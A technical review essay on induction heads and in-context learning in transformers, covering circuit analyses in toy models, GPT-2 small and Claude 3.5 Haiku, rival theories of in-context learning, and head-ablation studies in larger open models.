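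| The three-token version, with the copy-seeking heads treated in the queries as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with a rough rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The version that recovered 91% leaves several heads intact, so it explains little about how those heads work. The last version recovers almost as much with more specific claims, so it is the better explanation.

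The simple account scored only 35%, but much of what it left out is the same information in another form. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token in the text. All copies have the same embedding at that stage, so the head writes what it would have written if it had attended to the current token alone. The induction heads use this processed version of the token as well as the original. They also compare more than one token, as both Anthropic papers had said some induction heads do. The results are consistent with the basic rule, which is to find an earlier match and copy what came next, but they contradict the claim that the query comes straight from the embedding.

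The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. If the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, for instance, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". Scherlis's earlier test of induction heads replaced only their attention patterns and recovered 65% to 75%, but the two tests' figures aren't directly comparable because they used different replacements and baselines.

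When Redwood described the first experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper, they guessed roughly how much of the loss it would recover, so they evidently knew that the usual picture was a simplification. Readers of the papers had no such figure, and the result should make them cautious about larger models. Even for a model with only 16 heads, Redwood had to revise the account several times before it recovered 89% of the loss, and it recovered less when they counted all tokens instead of the selected ones. In a model with hundreds of heads, a head that passes the behavioural test may depend on many more paths that nobody has traced.

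### Induction heads in GPT-2 small

Redwood researchers also looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained as a general language model. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

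To find the heads responsible, the group started at the output and worked backwards. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's output along a chosen path with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the gap between the two names' logits shrank, that path carried information needed for the task. They call this method path patching, and say it generalises the causal mediation analysis that Vig's group had brought to language models.

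The circuit they found has 26 heads, which fall into seven classes. In the example it works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads send the same kind of signal, with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
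3. Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two further heads push against the right answer, which may limit the loss when the model is wrong. Eight backup heads take over when the name movers fail. The researchers found them by removing all three name movers, which shrank the gap between the names by only 5%.

Lieberum had found heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that behave like induction heads, but his test couldn't show where their inputs came from. Wang's group confirmed the behaviour on random tokens and found two previous-token heads that influence the keys of the induction heads, which is the K-composition that the framework paper described. This is good evidence that the induction circuit occurs outside toy models, although the group had no time to analyse the weights fully.

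But the induction heads in this circuit work differently from ordinary ones. An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went", which followed the first "John", and make "went" more likely. Here, later heads use the induction head's output to tell where "John" appeared earlier. When the researchers altered the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, performance fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main function doesn't always fully describe what it does. Recognising a head from toy models in a larger model is therefore not enough to establish what it does there.

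Even the pointer account may need correction. Researchers who later studied the circuit with sparse autoencoders concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In sentences with this structure, that is easy to mistake for tracking the name's position.

### How complete the circuit is

Wang's group ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences about three unrelated people. The average gap between the two names' logits was 0.46 smaller with the circuit alone than in the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

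A high score on this test can mislead. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job. Either would reproduce the model's behaviour, and a researcher who found one might miss the other. The group therefore also removed sets of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed:

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

The difference stayed small when the researchers chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst case, it rose to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, with a difference of 0.1, but it did worse when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The 26-head account therefore describes the model's normal behavior well but leaves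 out some parts of the model that can do the task.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used the circuit to predict a failure, a kind of practical test that Räuker's survey had called for. Since the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, an extra sentence in between that repeats "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The result confirms the prediction, though the paper concedes that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

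Casper's complaint about task selection also applies here. The group built all its sentences from 15 templates, and said it chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". A person can write that algorithm in three lines: list the names, delete any that occur twice and output the one that remains. The group defended narrow studies by comparing them to model organisms in biology, where work on one species leads to discoveries about others. Its first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, gave the comparison mixed support. A small set of heads again influenced the output directly, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

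Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token that is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier work on the circuit allows comparison. These are sensible reasons to reuse a well-studied task, but they also show how a convenient task can stay in use for years without anyone testing the method on randomly chosen tasks.

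### The missing MLP layers

Wang's group studied only attention heads, not MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. So even one of the most detailed accounts of an attention circuit in a real model doesn't explain layers that the task depends on. In a February 2023 summary, Chris Olah named the MLP layers as the framework paper's biggest weakness and also noted that Wang's group had analysed their circuit only on a narrow range of text.

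The obstacle isn't mainly the algebra. In a model with one layer, the path expansion reaches the neurons of the MLP layer almost unchanged. If $W_I$ is the matrix through which these neurons read the residual stream, their inputs are

$$W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_I W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

The first term gives the effect of the current token on each neuron, and the others give the effect of earlier tokens through each attention head. A nonlinear function then turns the inputs into activations, which affect the output logits linearly. But to follow the computation, a researcher has to know what each neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues had expected this to be possible, because the nonlinear function should make each neuron more likely to represent one thing. In practice they could make sense of few neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through a model that respond to groups of short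 phrases with similar meanings.

They suspected that the reason was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a word is a name. With two neurons, a network could represent three features as three directions at equal angles:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

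If only the first feature is present, reading along $v_1$ gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which a later layer can treat as absent. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the second and third occur together, their sum is $(-1, 0)$, and reading along $v_2$ or $v_3$ gives only $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The first neuron responds to all three features, so a researcher who looks only at that neuron will not find a single meaning.

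The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that have to communicate through it, which puts pressure on networks to use those dimensions sparingly. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so in a 50-layer model, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

By the time of Olah's summary, outside researchers had confirmed that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and Anthropic had shown superposition in toy models small enough to understand. Superposition was still a hypothesis about large models, with rivals such as the "polytope lens". This explanation for the limits of small attention-only models therefore rested partly on evidence from other toy models.

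Doubts about how much of a model's behaviour circuits explain outlasted the early work. In an opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic says that current work "fails to explain much of the performance of models", even after encouraging results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Experiments that remove induction heads from larger models can measure how much those heads contribute to few-shot learning, but they don't explain what the MLP layers contribute.

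### Tracing induction in a commercial model

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to get around superposition by looking for features as directions in the model's activity instead of trying to give each neuron a meaning. For some time, Anthropic's researchers used related tools to trace how features influence one another, but treated attention patterns as fixed. For an induction prompt, the method showed that a model had copied a word from earlier in the text, but not why it had attended to that word.

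Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by extending the framework paper's treatment of attention scores. Let the residual stream at the current position be a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the stream at an earlier position a sum of features $w_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Apart from terms for a constant bias and for whatever the autoencoder missed, the attention score is

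$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^T W_{QK}\, w_j$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. The framework paper's table had a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and here features replace tokens. These are features of the residual stream, so they can include the results of earlier MLP layers, which the toy models lacked.

The group gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", using the same two steps as the toy models. First, some heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it became a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Later heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to "Sally" and copied it.

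The attention depends on different information than in the toy circuit, though. In the first step, the heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" respond to a first name that follows a title, while an idealised previous-token head would respond only to position. In the second step, the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for such a name from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

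A longer example, with "Aunt Mary Sue", shows both kinds of matching at once. The second "Mary" matches a feature for "the token after Mary", which is the rule from 2021. Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The example supports the induction-heads paper's suggestion that large models also complete patterns by resemblance, and it traces some of the features involved, which that paper couldn't do. Kamath and colleagues reported further interactions and called even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

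The experiment is strong evidence that something like the induction circuit occurs in a large model, but it also shows that the analysis is much harder at that scale. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to change the prediction, probably because other heads compensate, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. They left the effect of token positions for later work. Their method explains the score at each position, but it doesn't automatically find the competition between positions that determines where a head attends. They also labelled each head by its behaviour on one prompt and didn't expect the labels to hold for text in general.

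The researchers used the same method to explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question and how it finds the opposite of a word, so the method isn't limited to copying. They had chosen these prompts too, and people still had to interpret the features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) goes further towards the automation that Räuker's group wanted. It describes a head by symbolic rules about which features interact, in a form meant to make the rules efficient to extract. But it starts from features found by another method, so any errors in those features carry over into the rules.

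The doubt about scale has lasted longest of the three. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), two months after Google DeepMind announced that it was giving such work lower priority. Nanda, who had helped write the framework paper and now led DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw the field as one useful tool among many for AI safety. By then he, Casper and Arthur Conmy, who had helped find the circuit in GPT-2 small, had joined Sharkey and colleagues in writing a survey of the field's open problems.

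## Does the training bump explain in-context learning?

For large models, the induction-heads paper bases its main claim on timing, arguing that induction heads probably cause the jump in the in-context learning score because the two appear together. Machine-learning academics were studying in-context learning at the same time, and several proposed explanations that don't involve induction heads. Some of these conflict with Anthropic's explanation, while others concern a different ability that is also called in-context learning.

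### Two meanings of one term

Brown and colleagues made in-context learning famous in 2020 with GPT-3, and they meant few-shot learning. Kaplan and colleagues, in their work on scaling laws that year, measured how the loss falls as a model gets further into a text. Olsson and colleagues adopted Kaplan's approach because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher chooses to test. They noted that overall loss correlates on average with performance on tasks. But two models can get the same in-context learning score and still differ greatly in what they learn from a few examples, as these invented losses show:

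| Loss in nats at the | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st token | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 10th token | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 50th token | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 500th token | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| **Score (50th minus 500th)** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

Between the first token and the 500th, the small model's loss falls by 3.9 nats and the large model's by 4.9. The large model gains one nat more from context, but the score excludes this difference because it arises before the 50th token. A prompt with three short translation examples may well end before the 50th token too.

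Averaging also hides differences between models. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a task that the text has just demonstrated. The small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7%, a loss of 5 nats, and the large model gives it 90%, a loss of 0.1 nats. This adds only 0.005 nats to the difference between their average losses.

Measurements also show that loss is an unreliable guide to few-shot learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues trained small models on artificial text and gave them prompts with 64 examples. A 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer had the same validation loss, 1.33, but accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%. The margins of error overlap, so this gap could be chance. The mismatch was clearer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads.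 Its loss was slightly worse, at 1.35, yet it got 95.8% of the answers right. These losses are averages over whole texts, not in-context learning scores, but the same caution applies to those scores.

### Why the score stays constant

In Anthropic's experiments, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters ended up with nearly the same in-context learning score, and further training after the phase change barely altered it. Hubinger wrote that he almost didn't believe this could be the full account. He thought it strange that larger models, which plainly do more interesting things with their prompts, would show this only as lower loss overall and not as a larger gain from context. He wondered whether there were hidden phase changes later in training, or whether it would help to think of in-context learning as mere task recognition.

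The induction-heads paper gives a partial answer. Olsson and colleagues first checked whether the result depended on which token positions they compared. They measured the fall in loss from various positions to the last token of an 8,192-token context, and the models still differed only slightly. By some of these measures, small models gained a little more. The group then found that large models gain most of their advantage over small models in the first ten tokens. Large models have learned more about the world, which may be why they need less context to interpret a text. After the first ten tokens, models of every size reduce their loss by roughly the same amount.

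This accounts for the large models' advantage, but doesn't explain why the remaining gains are so nearly equal. A large model starts from a lower loss, so the same reduction ought to be harder to achieve. The authors found it mysterious that large models' greater ability should offset this difficulty so exactly. They suggested that what a model learns from later context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways. If so, the reduction wouldn't get harder as the model improves.

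If a two-layer model can score as high as a large one, the score probably measures something that simple circuits can supply, which makes induction heads a good candidate for explaining it. But then the score can't capture whatever allows a large model to do few-shot tasks that a two-layer model can't. Evidence that induction heads explain the score therefore doesn't show that they explain few-shot learning, the ability most readers cared about.

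### Coincidence and cause

Even if one accepts the score, induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, such as the model learning to compose layers. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility. They note that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change, and that one might "naively" credit induction heads with that share, but they caution that they had few snapshots of the large models and that the mechanism may change later in training.

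The snapshots of the large models are too far apart to time the changes precisely. The group saved these models at step counts that double each time. Step 2,048 came at about 2.15 billion tokens, so the next snapshot came at 4.3 billion tokens or later, and the one after that at 8.6 billion or later. At most one snapshot can fall inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which the paper places the phase change. For the large models, "at the same time" therefore only means between the same two or three snapshots, and a good deal could happen in between. The 34 models also don't provide 34 independent coincidences, because all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

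The smeared-key experiment is some evidence against the common-cause objection. A one-layer model can't compose attention layers, yet it went through the phase change once its keys contained the previous token, so general composition can't have caused the change in that model. But smearing gives every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which a head might use for more than induction.

There is also a hint in the paper's data that mechanisms can change after the phase change. In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head developed in the second half of training. It isn't an induction head, but removing it affected the model's predictions in much the same way as reversing the phase change. The paper lists this head among its unexplained curiosities, and it is one reason to share the authors' lower confidence about the end of training.

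Later readers sometimes repeated the inference without the caution about it. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* is more careful than most. It describes induction heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two occur together, and it separately cites causal evidence from experiments that manipulate the heads.

### Recognising a task

Xie's group had proposed a different explanation of in-context learning four months before the induction-heads paper came out. Its standard example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 continues with "Polish". A head that only copies would give "German" or "Indian", because "Polish" isn't in the prompt. To produce it, the model has to infer that the prompt is about nationalities and then use what it learned about Curie in training.

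Xie and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference, in which one starts with several hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that best predict the evidence. Suppose that every document a model trains on has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as "short biography", that governs which words tend to follow which. To predict text well, the model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. It can then do the same with a prompt:

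$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

As the prompt gets longer, $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$ concentrates on the right concept, and the model answers as if someone had told it the task.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A biography moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". These unnatural joins between examples can count as evidence against the right concept. Suppose each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, but each join is twice as likely under the rival. The odds in favour of the right concept then grow by a factor of 1.5 per example and reach about 58 to 1 after ten examples. The group proved a general version of this. If $\theta^*$ is the right concept and each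 example has $k$ tokens, the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival $\theta$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up how well each token in an example distinguishes the two concepts (KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ). The right side is an upper limit on the damage done by the unnatural start of each example and by the separators between examples. Longer examples add terms to the left side only, so they help even if all the extra tokens are in the questions.

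To test the theory, the group generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text both learned from prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. The ability disappeared when the training text came from a single concept or consisted of random transitions, and when the prompts came from concepts that weren't in the training text.

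The LSTM's success is a problem for any claim that all in-context learning depends on induction heads, since an LSTM has no attention heads. Olsson and colleagues replied that the artificial text probably doesn't draw on transformers' strengths, and that LSTMs may be better at imitating hidden Markov models. They said that transformers learn more from context than LSTMs do on natural text, and offered induction heads as a major reason. This is a fair defence, because their claim was only about transformers trained on natural text. But they concede that a network can learn from examples in its prompt without induction heads, if the data favour another mechanism.

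The two explanations also operate at different levels. The Bayesian one describes what an ideal predictor would do. It assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and does not specify which components perform the inference, so induction heads could be part of how a transformer does it. The Stanford group suggested that a model might handle some new concepts if it learned general operations "such as copying or reordering".

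Recognition and copying may also matter at different points in a text. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of later work, reports an upper bound on prediction error of $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of $\tau$ tokens. If $N$ concepts are equally likely, a Bayesian predictor gives any document at least $1/N$ of the probability that the right concept gives it. Not knowing the concept can therefore add at most $\log N$ nats to the loss over the whole document, which is 13.8 nats for a million concepts. If the added loss per token falls steadily, it can be at most 0.28 nats at the 50th token, and in practice it would be far less. Real documents mix topics and switch between them, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that recognising a document's concept mostly helps with the early tokens, where large models gain their advantage, and that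 something else produces much of the 0.4 nats gained later. An obvious candidate is the copying of repeated names and phrases, which induction heads do.

Researchers also dispute whether large language models are even approximately Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites a test based on the martingale property. Under this property, if a Bayesian forecaster gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads, simulates the next few tosses from that forecast and updates on them, the new forecasts must still average 60%, because simulated tosses contain no new information. Researchers found that language models violate this property, and argued that the models' in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. The small transformers of 2021 weren't ideal reasoners either, since shuffling the same four examples changed their accuracy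 by 10% to 40%.

### What the training data must contain

Language models learn from their prompts without being designed to, so some researchers asked which features of the training data produce this ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question at DeepMind and reported them in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The model saw eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then had to label a ninth.

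During training, every character kept the same label, so the model could succeed by memorising labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the character it had to label also appeared three times among the eight, so the model could look up the label instead. Another character also appeared three times, which stopped the model from simply repeating the most common label. The group tested in-context learning with two characters the model had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Memorised labels couldn't help with these, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

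The transformers learned to use the context only if the training data were bursty and contained many rare characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Giving the same character different labels in different sequences also helped. These changes made memorising harder, and in most experiments models that got better at either memorising or using the context got worse at the other. Some models first learned to use the context and later drifted back to memorising.

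Language models both memorise and learn from context, and the group found a condition under which their models did too. They made the $x$-th most common character appear with probability proportional to $1/x^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes a few characters dominate. At $\alpha = 0$, all characters were equally rare and the models relied on context alone. At $\alpha = 3$, the three most common characters made up 97% of the data and the models only memorised. At $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters made up about 29% of the data, and the models memorised these and used context for the rest. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same distribution, with $\alpha$ close to 1.

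Chan and colleagues explained these results without induction heads, but their task is very close to what an induction head does. The model is given a character followed by its label, then the character again, and should produce the label. Because different people drew the characters, the model has to match them by resemblance. The results therefore complement the Anthropic account more than they compete with it. They help explain why a transformer would learn such a circuit, and Lieberum had similarly said that the usefulness of induction depends on the data. The drift back to memorising also shows that, at least in this setting, how a model solves a task can change long after it first learns to use its context.

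The DeepMind group disagreed more directly with Xie's group. They objected to a growing view that language models only draw on examples from their training, since their own models could label characters they had never seen. They also got the opposite result for LSTMs, which never did better than chance on this task despite a thorough search for good settings. The difference between the tasks could explain both results. Predicting text from a hidden Markov model means continually estimating the current state, which suits an LSTM, while labelling a new character means looking back at one particular item, which suits attention. So a result about one kind of in-context learning may not hold for another.

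### Fitting a rule to the examples

Late in 2022, Ekin Akyürek's group and Johannes von Oswald's group proposed that a transformer can run a learning algorithm in a single pass over its prompt. Both groups trained transformers on prompts made of number pairs, with a new linear function for the model to work out in each prompt. Akyürek's group proved that a transformer can in principle use standard methods for fitting a line, including gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks. Trained models also behaved much like these methods. As *AutoElicit* summarises one finding, they closely matched predictors trained through gradient descent.

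Von Oswald's group made the connection to attention especially clear. Let the examples be pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the rule to be learned be $y = w \cdot x$. Start from $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, with step size $\eta$. The new weights are $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$$

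This has the form of an attention head without the softmax, where the query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and there are two examples, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = 5$. For the query $(1,0)$ the prediction is 2, the value of the matching example, which an induction head would also return. For the query $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ the prediction is 3.5, which doesn't appear in the prompt.

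Von Oswald and colleagues therefore suggested that an induction head might be a special case of in-context gradient descent. The analogy also covers the first head of the circuit. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ arrive as separate tokens, an earlier layer has to bring each pair together before the step above can work, and a previous-token head does this.

The result also affects the safety argument in the induction-heads paper, which had reported no evidence of mesa-optimisers. Von Oswald's group described their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers because the models improve a small internal predictor as they process their input. Safety researchers worry about something much stronger, a model that pursues goals of its own. Still, finding a lookup circuit doesn't rule out optimisation in the technical sense, since the same arithmetic can fit both descriptions. It is uncertain how much of this applies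 to language models, because both groups trained their transformers on regression problems rather than text. A method that a small model learns when nothing else is useful may be rare in a model trained to predict web pages.

### What must form before an induction head

Other researchers accepted that induction heads matter for some tasks and asked why they appear so suddenly. In 2023, Gautam Reddy trained a small attention network on a simplified version of the DeepMind labelling task. In-context learning arrived abruptly, together with an induction head, and then competed with memorisation. The network reproduced the main effects of the data and was simple enough to analyse. The study joined the two lines of research by showing that, in this task, bursty data with many rare classes lead to in-context learning through an induction head.

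Reddy attributed the abruptness to a chain of steps, each of little use without the others. As a rough illustration of why such a chain leads to a sudden change, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of three steps, and let the benefit to the model be their product. When all three are at 0.1, strengthening $a$ improves the product at a rate of only $bc = 0.01$, so training changes $a$ slowly. When all three have reached 0.5, the rate is 0.25, or 25 times higher. Progress is therefore slow for a long time and then very fast, although nothing outside the network has changed.

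In 2024, Aaditya Singh, who had worked on the DeepMind paper, and colleagues tested the idea by holding parts of the computation fixed throughout training, as if the network had already learned them, and measuring how quickly it learned the rest. This let them separate three steps: copying information from the previous token, matching the current item against it, and copying the label to the output. These steps interacted to produce the phase change. They also found that a network can develop several induction heads, more than it seems to need for the task, and that the heads' effects add up.

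These experiments are stronger evidence about cause than the original snapshots, because the researchers controlled the steps instead of watching them appear. They also support part of the common-cause objection, because a previous-token head has to form along with the induction head, and other circuits could use it. The previous-token head had few other uses in the small networks of 2023 and 2024, but it may have many in a large language model.

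In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified both the task and the transformer so that they could prove how the weights change during training. They showed that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

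If something similar holds for real models, researchers could test the causal claim by varying the context length, predicting when induction heads should form, and checking whether the whole gain in in-context learning moves with them. The smeared-key experiment followed the same logic, but it could only make the heads form earlier and gave no formula for when they would form. The theory covers a modified transformer on a minimal task, so it explains when an induction head forms there, but not how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on one.

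### Where the accounts compete

Many of these explanations are compatible, because they deal with tasks that require different things from a model:

| Task | What the model must do | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A name from earlier in a novel comes up again | Copy from the text | Induction head |
| A new handwritten character returns with its label | Match by resemblance, then copy | Induction head that matches by resemblance |
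| Names followed by nationalities | Recognise the task and recall a fact | Bayesian inference |
| Number pairs from an unknown linear function | Calculate a value that isn't in the prompt | Gradient descent or a similar method |

The claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models competes with the other accounts only if it covers the last two rows. Olsson and colleagues allowed for this by including heads that match and copy abstract features as well as tokens. At the nationality prompt, a head might copy the idea of "a nationality" from the earlier answers, and later layers might combine it with Marie Curie. That is plausible, but the later layers that recall the fact would then be partly responsible for the answer. If the definition also includes any head that compares the current token with earlier ones and brings information forward, the claim becomes true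 of almost everything attention does and is too broad to tell us much about a particular circuit.

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts compete less than they appear to. A good method for fitting a line gives nearly the same predictions as Bayesian inference about lines, and Akyürek's larger transformers moved towards the Bayesian answer. Behaviour alone can't always distinguish the two accounts, so researchers have to look inside the model. They can also remove induction heads and see which tasks the model does worse on. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with every induction head switched off, two smaller language models fell to chance on artificial sequences, while one with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance.

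## Tests that remove induction heads from larger models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from their small models, so they did not run the most direct test of their claim about large ones. Other researchers ran that test on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these researchers measured few-shot learning instead of the in-context learning score, and their first results seemed to contradict one another.

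### Overlap in a model with 66 billion parameters

OPT-66B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, was the largest public model of its type when Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, asked how much of it few-shot learning needs. It has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, 4,608 heads in all. Removing each head in turn would have taken too long, so the group estimated its importance from gradients. If $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the right answer, the importance of the head is

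$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,A_h^T\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

The quantity between the bars approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero.

The group computed these scores on 14 datasets of question answering, commonsense reasoning and language understanding, using prompts with no examples, one example or five. They then set heads to zero, 10% at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP layers without much loss of accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and only about 10% when it had some.

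Bansal and colleagues also scored every head for prefix matching and copying on random tokens. Only a small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, scored well on prefix matching. They then pruned heads from least to most important and tracked how much of the total prefix-matching score remained. Most of it was left after they removed the least important 20% of heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. Most of the heads that could be removed without hurting task performance were therefore not induction heads. Copying scores showed no such pattern, since even unimportant heads copied to some extent.

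The group thought this overlap reinforced the argument of the induction-heads paper, but overlap is much weaker evidence than a causal test. The group had removed unimportant heads but never the induction heads as a group. A head that matches prefixes on random tokens can matter for a physics question because of something else it does. The importance scores also combine learning from the prompt with everything else a task requires, and a model can answer many commonsense questions without examples. A causal test has to remove the induction heads, compare the damage with that from removing other heads, and check whether the model loses the improvement it gets from examples and not just its general competence.

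### Heads that carry the task

Before anyone published such a test, Todd, Li and colleagues identified another candidate mechanism for in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), they found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, which they called a function vector.

Take a prompt that lists words with their opposites. To find the heads that carry "give the opposite", one first runs the model on many such prompts and averages each head's output, which gives $\bar a^t$ for head $a$ and task $t$. Next one shuffles the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything. Finally, one runs a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with that head's output overwritten by the average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

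$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The function vector is the sum of the averages from the best heads. When researchers insert it into a prompt with no examples, or into ordinary prose, the model still carries out the task. Todd and colleagues could also, to some extent, add two vectors to get one for a more complex task.

An induction head copies a token, while a function-vector head carries information about which task to perform. Later layers can use that information to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as Marie Curie's nationality. This made function-vector heads a natural explanation for the tasks that copying handles worst. But triggering a task with a vector doesn't show how much a model normally depends on the heads that carry it, or what induction heads contribute alongside them.

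### Removing 1% of the heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing test by removing induction heads from two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. InternLM2-20B is larger than any model in the 2022 paper. They ranked all heads by prefix matching on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times, then removed the top 1% or 3%. In Llama, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

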